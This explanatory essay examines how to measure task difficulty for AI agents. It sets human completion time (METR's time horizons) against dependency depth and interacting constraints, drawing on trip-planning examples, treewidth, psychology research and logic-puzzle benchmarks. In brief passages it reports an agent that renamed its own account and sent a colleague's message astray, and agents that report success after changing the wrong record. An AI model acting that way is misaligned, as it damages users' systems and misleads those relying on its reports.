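# Measuring agent reliability by interacting constraints instead of task duration

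## What duration, steps and constraints each measure

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. An agent fixing a software bug may search the code, edit several files, run the tests and edit again. Other agents process refunds, change bookings or update insurance claims. People who delegate such work want to know which tasks the agent will get right, so they need a way to measure how hard a task is.

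Task difficulty is usually measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the best-known scale of this kind from timed software tasks. Time is easy to understand, and agents do tend to fail more often on longer tasks. But a task can take long because there is a lot to do, or because its parts are tightly linked, so that a choice in one place limits the choices left in another. Seating twelve relatives who don't get along around one table takes less time than renaming a hundred files, but it can go wrong in ways that renaming files can't, because each seat assigned limits where the others can sit. Whether "hard for an agent" should mean long or tightly linked is an open question, and answering it requires measuring the two separately.

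### One attempt and twenty

An agent's reliability is the probability that it completes a task correctly, including when it repeats the same task. Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines two other metrics, which need repeated attempts: pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the probability that all k succeed.

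The share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt can be much higher than the share it solves every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking under a cancellation policy, and ran each task twenty times. It graded the final state of the company's records, since an agent can report success after changing the wrong record. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 47.5% on all twenty. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

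If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of solving every task, it would solve about 0.03% of them twenty times in a row. It solved nearly half of them twenty times in a row, so the tasks differ greatly. The model hardly ever fails on many of them, and fails sometimes or always on the rest. A good measure of difficulty would predict which tasks are in each group. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (The paper uses "reliability" more broadly, to include robustness to changed conditions and the severity of failures.)

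### Five ways to size a task

Human completion time is the measured or estimated time a skilled person takes to finish a task. Researchers use it to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the human completion time at which they predict the agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%.

The number of steps is how many actions the agent takes. It is easy to get from logs, but it partly reflects how much trouble the agent had. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. They also describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from the only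 two changes made outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose counting what the task requires instead of what the agent did. The amount of work is the number of separately checkable stages a task requires, whether or not they depend on one another. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage needs the previous one's result. For a hundred independent renames, the amount of work is 100 and the depth is 1. Both counts are 4 for a task that requires changing a database's layout, then the code that stores data in it, then the interface other programs call, then the program customers use. A person could plausibly spend an afternoon on either task. Both counts depend on how someone divides the task into stages, as Peng and colleagues concede, so two careful annotators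 may disagree.

Local difficulty is how often a given agent fails a single stage when it starts that stage from a correct state. It is separate from both counts, and it depends on the agent and its tools as much as on the task. The same code change may be easy when a failing test points to the faulty line, and hard when the agent gets no feedback until the end.

A constraint is a condition that a correct result must satisfy. Constraints interact when they share a variable or a piece of state, so that a choice made for one limits the choices left for another. Interaction and depth can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both involve parts that depend on each other. A long column of additions is deep because every running total needs the previous one, but the solver never makes a choice that might have to be revised. The seating plan for the family dinner has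 interaction without depth, because no seat has to be filled first but every seat limits the others.

### How errors compound without any interaction

Suppose a task needs n stages, an agent gets each one right with probability p, the outcomes are independent, and the agent has no chance to repair a mistake. Then the probability that it gets all of them right is

P = p^n

If an agent makes eight independent edits, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95^8, or about 66%, even though no edit makes another harder. The chance that every edit succeeds drops below one half at the fourteenth edit, or at the sixty-ninth if each has a 99% chance of success.

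Success rates should therefore fall as tasks get longer, even if agents have no special weakness in long tasks. Peng and colleagues use p^n as a null model for this decline. In their example, an agent that makes single repairs with 80% success has to make four. If it completes all four 41% of the time, compounding explains the result, since 0.8^4 is about 0.41. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something else has also lowered its success rate, but the 10% figure isn't enough to identify the cause. Earlier edits may have spoiled the code, a long transcript may have distracted the model, or the agent may have lost track of the goal.

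The formula also gives the same answer for a chain. If each of the eight edits builds on the previous one, and the agent still gets each right 95% of the time when the earlier ones are right, it completes the whole chain 66% of the time. The average number of correct edits does change, from 7.6 when the edits are independent to 6.4 in a chain where one error ruins everything after it. All-or-nothing grading doesn't capture that difference, so dependency depth lowers such a score only when it comes with another difficulty, such as work that gets harder as the history grows.

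### A trip with four choices

Interacting constraints cause a different kind of failure. Consider a trip with a flight, a hotel, a restaurant and a guided tour, and ten options for each. The search space, which is the set of all combinations, valid or not, has 10^4 = 10,000 members. Now add constraints between pairs of items. For example, the flight must land before the hotel's reception closes, and the restaurant must be within walking distance of the hotel. Suppose each constraint allows a random quarter of the possible pairs, independently of the other constraints. Each constraint then divides the expected number of valid trips by four. Three constraints leave 10,000 × (1/4)^3, or about 156. Six constraints, one for every pair of items, leave about 2.4.

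These figures are averages, so some trips with six constraints will have no valid combination. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the constraints are independent. A hotel in the centre is probably close to both the restaurant and the start of the tour, so meeting one constraint makes meeting the other more likely, and more combinations are valid than the formula predicts. A fixed budget can make fewer combinations valid, because a good flight leaves less money for a good hotel.

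Computer scientists call such a task a constraint satisfaction problem. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) defines this as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints, which are relations that must hold among the variables. The trip has four variables, each with a domain of ten values. A constraint graph is a drawing of the task in which the nodes are the variables and the edges are the constraints linking them.

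The drawing matters because difficulty depends on which choices the constraints connect, as well as on how many constraints there are. Three constraints can form a chain from flight to hotel to restaurant to tour, or a triangle among flight, hotel and restaurant that leaves the tour free. Both versions have about 156 valid trips on average. But an agent that chooses in order, always picks an option compatible with its earlier picks, and never goes back is more likely to get stuck in the triangle. In the chain, each new choice has to satisfy one constraint, and the chance that at least one of ten options does so is 1 − (3/4)^10, or 94%. In the triangle, the restaurant has to satisfy two constraints at once, and the chance drops to 48%. With all six constraints, the tour has to satisfy three at once, and the chance is 15%.

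| Version of the trip | Constraints | Valid trips, on average | Agent finishes without revising a choice | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 156 | 84% | 1 |
| Triangle, tour free | 3 | 156 | 45% | 2 |
| Every pair linked | 6 | 2.4 | 7% | 3 |

This imaginary agent never makes a local mistake. Its local difficulty is zero except where its earlier choices have left nothing to pick, so p^n, with p measured on single choices, would predict success every time. The percentages show how often a choice that looked harmless later leaves the agent with no valid option. They don't predict how often real agents succeed, because real agents can go back and revise. Adding a constraint doesn't always make a task harder, since it can also rule out bad options early, and in some puzzles the extra information helps.

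The last column gives the treewidth, a standard measure of how entangled the constraints are. It is defined by sorting the variables into overlapping groups, with every constraint inside at least one group, and joining the groups into a tree (a graph without loops) so that the groups containing any given variable form one connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. The chain needs only groups of two, so its treewidth is 1. When every pair is linked, one group must contain all four variables, so the treewidth is 3.

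Treewidth indicates how many things a solver has to consider together, however cleverly it divides up the problem. For the chain, a solver can note which hotels fit some flight, then which restaurants fit one of those hotels, then which tours fit one of those restaurants. That takes at most 300 checks of pairs, while there are 10,000 full combinations. The lecture slides *Structural complexity of CSPs* use the same procedure to prove that tree-shaped problems are easy. For tangled graphs, the time such methods take grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, as *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) explains. A problem of input size n and treewidth k can be solved in n^O(k) time, and *Can You Beat Treewidth?* (2010) shows that no algorithm can do significantly better, even on a restricted family of graphs. The tutorial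 *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) explains that such results assume the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be.

These theorems describe the worst case for algorithms. A language model planning a trip may not use such an algorithm, and many problems with densely interacting constraints have easy instances. Treewidth might predict where agents fail, but only experiments can show how well.

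### The same idea in psychology

Psychologists have made a similar distinction about human thinking. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measured the complexity of a mental step by the number of interacting variables a person must hold in mind at once. Choosing a restaurant by price relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, the choice relates three. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but is easy, because each step relates only a few variables. Halford and colleagues proposed a soft limit of about four variables, which people get around by treating several variables as one familiar unit or by splitting the task into smaller steps. Splitting works only if it loses no information, but when it works, the number of variables mentioned in a task can overstate its complexity.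 A later experiment, *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), asked participants to interpret graphs of interacting variables. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), and some of them said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart". Accuracy and speed fell from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

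This measure is closely related to element interactivity, a concept from John Sweller's cognitive load theory of teaching. Element interactivity is the number of elements a learner must process at once to understand something. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) contrast the many symbols of the periodic table, which can be learned one by one, with the few symbols of an equation, which make sense only together. They count 28 interacting elements when a novice solves a/b = c for a, but only one for an expert who remembers the whole procedure. Counting constraints for agents is difficult for the same reason, because a model that has seen thousands of similar database changes in training may treat several interacting constraints as one step.

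*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies Halford's measure to language models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2, all since overtaken by newer models, on problems that varied how many items a solver must relate at once. On grids of numbers with a missing entry, performance fell by 45% as that number rose from 3 to 9. Across the benchmark, the decline persisted when the total number of items stayed the same and when the models had more computation to spend on their answers. This is decent evidence that the number of items a model must relate at once matters separately from the total number of items. A biology task in the same benchmark is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 93% as the number of related species rose from 5 to 20, but the models also had to name those species, and longer lists allow more ordinary mistakes. If a model had a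 95% chance of naming each species correctly, compounding alone would reduce its chance of a perfect list from 77% for 5 species to 36% for 20.

Experiments with people have varied the number of variables to relate separately from the number of steps. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports that people took about 4.4 seconds on problems that related two variables, 7.2 seconds with three and 9.8 with four. They took about 5.9 seconds on one-step problems and 8.4 on two-step ones. Human completion time rises with both, so a long time alone doesn't show which one caused it.

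## METR's software tasks and human completion time as a measure

That mixture can be an advantage. Most things that make a task hard for a person also make it slow, such as extra steps, more variables to relate at once, unfamiliar material, and mistakes to find and undo. Human completion time combines them in a unit that everyone understands, and nobody has to decide in advance which of them matters or how to divide the task into stages. It also includes some of the effect of interacting constraints, since those slow people down too. A count of constraints is therefore worth making only if it predicts something about agents that completion time does not.

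Time also makes very different tasks comparable. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's scale with a suite of 170 tasks. The suite includes identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another task, writing graphics-card code to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Few benchmarks cover such a range. GPT-2, released in 2019, would fail nearly every task in a benchmark that can challenge a recent model, and a recent model would solve nearly every task in one designed to be hard for GPT-2, so neither benchmark could measure the gap between the two models.

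The main argument for duration, though, is that it predicts how often agents succeed. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models they tested, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in those averages. METR timed people without using the agents' results, so the relationship could easily have been weak. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post published with the paper, suggests that the relationship exists because agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the skills or knowledge for a single step. On that view, human time predicts success because it is roughly proportional to the number of steps. Compounding errors would make success less likely on longer tasks anyway, as in Toby Ord's proposal that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work.

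### How METR calculates a time horizon

The 2025 suite had three parts. Sixty-six tasks represent single actions by a software developer and take between one and thirty seconds. Ninety-seven tasks from a collection called HCAST take between one minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning, and METR counts each as eight hours long. A program scores every task. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in 79 families.

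METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale based on ratios, where going from ten minutes to twenty counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

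The calculation leaves out failed attempts. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Some tasks have no usable measurement, for example because too few people solved them, and METR uses an expert's figure for those. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts their share at 29% of the enlarged suite.

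Each agent then attempts each task several times. The 2025 paper used eight runs, and METR now uses six. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold at human performance and counts anything above it as a success. Finally it fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human completion time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β are the values that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the predicted probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

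Kwa and colleagues found that the time at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a fivefold gap, β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and the curve gives these predictions:

| Human completion time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
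| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The curve is shallow. Doubling the length of a two-hour task lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 36%, and the chance reaches 99% only for tasks of half a minute. The half-minute figure comes from extending the curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for real agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR reports its measurements, explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

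The table looks discouraging for people who delegate work, because they usually want a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%, but it applies only when they know nothing about a task except how long it takes.

### The horizons so far

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using only models from 2024, they calculated a doubling time of 143 days.

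The suite soon became too easy to measure new models precisely. Cotra (2026) described the problem from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved nearly every task in the suite, and the 50% point of a curve is hard to locate when the agent succeeds on almost all the tasks. Cotra adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than medium or short ones, and that the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

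METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

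If agents can complete a programming job but can't design an evaluation that takes a person the same number of hours, or the reverse, completion time leaves out something important. One possible factor is how easily the result can be checked. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

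METR's calculation treats the human completion times as exact, although they are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

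It makes sense that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons, because an error that multiplies every task's completion time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor and doesn't change the growth rate. One bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test might change the growth rate. If METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, the measured times for long tasks would be too short. The trend doesn't help much in choosing which tasks to give an agent, because that decision depends on the horizon itself.

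### A thousand one-hour problems

METR also explains on its page that it wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. By this standard, an agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could have shared out the problems and worked in parallel. METR takes the same view of searching ten million words of text for a few facts. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

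METR's idea of length therefore already includes dependence. The thousand problems are a large amount of work with a dependency depth of 1, and METR assigns them the length of a single problem. By the same reasoning, renaming a hundred files is one very short task repeated a hundred times.

But METR uses this rule to decide which tasks belong in the suite, and doesn't adjust the times afterwards. A ten-hour task counts as ten hours whether somebody else could have done four hours of it in parallel or every decision in it affects every other. The rule excludes the most loosely connected work but doesn't measure differences among the remaining tasks.

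METR's exclusion of loose bundles of small jobs also makes its results harder to interpret. The long tasks that remain probably have parts that depend on each other, so length and dependence may well increase together. Human time might then predict success partly because it is a proxy for dependence. Testing this would require short tasks with a lot of dependence and long tasks with little, and METR leaves out the latter.

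The rule sensibly keeps repetition from inflating an agent's horizon, but repetition still matters for reliability. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each of the thousand problems has about a 0.004% chance of solving them all. That figure matters to an accountant with a thousand invoices to pay, even if paying them all takes no more ability than paying one.

### Whose hours

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes could take a contractor from fifty minutes to three hours, so the task's measured length depends on whom METR times.

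METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. That is a reasonable comparison for an agent that also starts without that knowledge. But it means, as METR points out, that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee's working day.

Experience also complicates counting constraints. A maintainer who remembers which files depend on one another is like Chen and colleagues' expert, who treats a whole equation as one familiar step. But constraints may have one advantage, because a correct change has to respect the same dependencies in the code whoever makes it. A count taken from the code would therefore be the same for the maintainer and the contractor, even though they would not find the work equally hard.

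### Tasks an agent always solves and tasks it never solves

The most thorough test of human time as a predictor comes from Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, who reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, the log-odds that agent j solves task i are

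α_j − β θ_i

where α_j is the agent's ability and θ_i is the difficulty of the task for AI. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) METR's curve amounts to assuming that θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let θ follow any smooth curve that doesn't fall as human time rises. They also let each task, and each family of tasks, be harder or easier than its length suggests.

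Much of what they found supports METR. Across the whole suite, human time strongly predicts difficulty for AI. Their estimates of ability, which don't depend on converting anything into hours, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), so METR's method evidently compares the agents well. The results are more mixed on whether hours are the right way to describe what the agents can do.

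The difficulty curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. A small improvement can therefore raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't establish the reason, but one plausible explanation is that people spend much of a 20-minute task looking things up and typing. METR notes that agents look up fewer things and often write code in one go, so those minutes may add little difficulty for them.

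Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families that they had left out of the fitting, and the flat region improved its predictions. Their estimates beat the straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. But most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the two curves nearly coincide, so the flat region has little effect on the estimated horizon of a current agent. It matters more as a warning about tasks longer than METR's present ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay straight when METR adds such tasks, and a method that assumes a straight line won't reveal a bend.

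They also found that for 83% of agent-task pairs, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If human completion time determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

If every task near an agent's 50% horizon had a 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all agree only about 3% of the time, since the chance of six successes is 1/64 and so is the chance of six failures. METR reports much more agreement for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved around a third every time, failed around a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% horizon is mostly an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, as with the business tasks that Claude Opus 5 either solved twenty times in a row or didn't.

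So tasks of the same length differ in some lasting way that affects whether an agent can do them. We can't tell from the size of the gap what the difference is. Some tasks may resemble the model's training data. Others may have tightly interacting constraints, or give the agent no feedback until the end. Part of the gap may also come from bad measurements of human time, since a 20-minute task that METR wrongly rated at two hours will look like a two-hour task that agents always solve.

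Some of the difference may come from how well a specific agent is suited to a specific task. Nguyen and Fithian note that an agent's general ability and a task's general difficulty don't fully describe how that agent will do on that task. For example, one model may have seen a programming library in training while another hasn't. No property of the task alone, including its constraints, could predict this part of the difference.

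Still, finding the missing properties would be very useful in practice. Someone who knows only that a task takes a person two hours has no good reason to trust an agent like GPT-5 with it, but if they could also pick out the third of tasks that it solves every time, they could delegate two-hour jobs with confidence.

### The search for what time misses

METR made an early attempt to identify such properties when Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, meant to capture how real work differs from tidy test problems. The factors include whether resources are limited, whether the situation is new, and whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Agents improved over time at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to lower success at a given time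 without slowing progress.

That is direct evidence that human time leaves out something useful, but only indirect evidence about constraints. A limited resource, such as the budget for a trip, creates interacting constraints because using it for one part of the task leaves less for the others. But a new situation can be difficult even when no constraints interact, and a combined score can't separate the effects of limited resources from those of new situations.

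Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. These categories describe how a run visibly went wrong, so they can't show how often an earlier choice caused the failure. An agent that gives up may have made a choice an hour earlier that left it no valid way to finish, and an agent that repeats a failed action may be trying to meet a requirement that an earlier choice has ruled out.

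In 2026, a researcher working with METR's task data ran a broader search and found almost no relationship between a task's features and how much better or worse models did on it than their fitted time curves predicted. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment, explore it, and grade the task on about 25 features, most of them yes or no. The search covered four recent models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

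Several of the features are closely related to dependence. Two of these were whether a task consists of short pieces, each taking no more than 5% of the total time, and whether a team could finish in less than a tenth of the time one person needs. The grader also judged whether experts could easily hand the work over to one another partway through, and whether the agent was likely to have to throw away a partly working solution. Almost none of the features the researcher tested showed a clear relationship with the models' successes. The exception was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and that was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

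This counts somewhat against the idea that interaction explains the gap. If separable tasks were much easier for agents than their length suggests, even rough grades might have shown it. But the test was weak because the statistical uncertainty was wide, the researcher had checked only a few of GPT-5.4's grades, and a yes-or-no grade hides most of the variation in a property like separability. METR's rule about the thousand problems may also have removed most of the separable tasks before the analysis began, leaving too little variation for separability to explain much.

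More importantly, nobody recorded how many constraints a correct solution had to satisfy or how many of them shared a variable. A yes-or-no grade for separability can't replace these counts, as the trips in the previous section show. Four people couldn't choose the flight, hotel, restaurant and tour independently under either the chain of three constraints or the full set of six, so both trips would get the same grade. But an agent that never revises a choice gets stuck far more often with the full set.

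Real work may be messier than any task in METR's suite. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automated tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons it derives from METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

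Those ratios are uncertain. METR hadn't measured the horizons in question, so Naam uses estimates converted from scores on a different index of AI capability. The tasks that employees give an agent also differ from test problems in many ways at once, and some of those tasks may be impossible. Even if the true ratio is several times smaller, an hour of work inside an AI company is still much harder for an agent than an hour of work in METR's suite.

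### Outside software

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its 2025 study of other domains, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, found exponential growth like that in software, but with very different horizons. Separate scales for each kind of work could handle those differences, but video-understanding tasks posed a more serious problem. Nguyen and Fithian recount that human time on these tasks had only a low correlation with AI success, and that METR concluded the horizon wasn't a sound measure for that kind of task.

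Completion time can be a poor measure of difficulty for questions about video. A person may need two hours to answer a trivial question about a two-hour film, such as the colour of a car in the last scene, because watching the film takes that long. A question about a one-minute clip could be harder if the viewer has to work out who can see whom from where. In a software task, most of the time goes into solving the problem, so completion time is a better measure of its difficulty.

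The weak relationship extends beyond video. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) drew on thousands of evaluations by workers of how AI handled tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian summarise the result as showing that human time poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. That is a serious limit on duration as a general measure, because people delegate far more than self-contained software problems. Nguyen and Fithian add that this doesn't rule out a single scale of difficulty. Tasks may still have a consistent order from easy to hard for AI, which something other than human time predicts better.

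OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, allows a rougher comparison between what is hard for people and what is hard for agents. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents, compared with 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people. Human difficulty therefore carries some information about agent difficulty. But someone who gave an agent only the tasks that people find easy would still be giving it a hard task nearly half the time, and would be withholding the almost one quarter of human-hard tasks that aren't hard for agents.

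## Logic grid puzzles and random constraint problems

Logic puzzles are a good way to check whether interacting constraints predict failure, because whoever generates a puzzle knows exactly which constraints it contains and which of them share a variable. Nobody recorded this for METR's software tasks. Puzzles do differ a lot from the work people delegate to agents, since a model reads a page of text and writes one answer, usually without tools, and can't break anything along the way.

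### Three houses and six clues

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,000 generated logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a row of two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Every value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house, and the clues leave only one possible arrangement. There are 40 puzzles for each of the 25 combinations of house and attribute counts.

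One of the small puzzles has three houses. The occupants are Arnold, Eric and Peter, their drinks are milk, tea and water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues, slightly shortened, are:

1. Arnold isn't in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer isn't in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
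6. The milk drinker isn't in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so the milk can't be in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric and the milk are therefore in the third house, and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house and Eric lives in the third, so Arnold lives in the second and drinks water. That leaves Peter and the tea for the first house. The photographer isn't in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

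Three names can go into three houses in 3! = 6 ways, and so can three drinks and three hobbies, which makes 6^3 = 216 arrangements before anyone reads a clue. If we apply the clues in order, the number of arrangements left falls to 144, 48, 32, 6, 3 and finally 1. For N houses and M attributes, the search space is

(N!)^M

The number of possible arrangements grows much faster with houses than with attributes. A puzzle with two houses and six attributes has twelve cells to fill in and 64 arrangements. One with six houses and two attributes also has twelve cells, but 518,400 arrangements. The largest puzzles, with six of each, have about 1.4 × 10^17 arrangements.

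### What a solver conflict measures

Lin and colleagues also ran every puzzle through Z3, a widely used program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. A solver like Z3 picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and picks a value for another. If the consequences contradict each other, which is called a conflict, the solver identifies the choices that caused it, records that they can't occur together, and goes back to change one of them.

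Suppose a solver starts the puzzle above by putting Eric in the first house. Clue 2 puts the milk there too, and clue 4 then requires a cook in the house to its left. No such house exists, so this counts as one conflict. Neither clue alone rules out Eric living in the first house, but together they do, because both involve the milk.

This is why conflicts track interaction better than the number of clues does. A puzzle with nine clues that each put one name, drink or hobby into a numbered house would have more clues than the six above, but you could solve it by copying them out. Adding a seventh clue to the original puzzle, that Peter lives in the first house, would make it easier.

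Conflict counts depend on which values the solver tries first, so Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the counts. The counts also don't measure dependency depth. A puzzle with no conflicts typically needs only a chain of deductions, like the one that solved the example, and the count stays at zero however long that chain is.

### Accuracy falls faster than compounding predicts

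Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four bands by search-space size and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model filled in every cell correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | 10^10 or more | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
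| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

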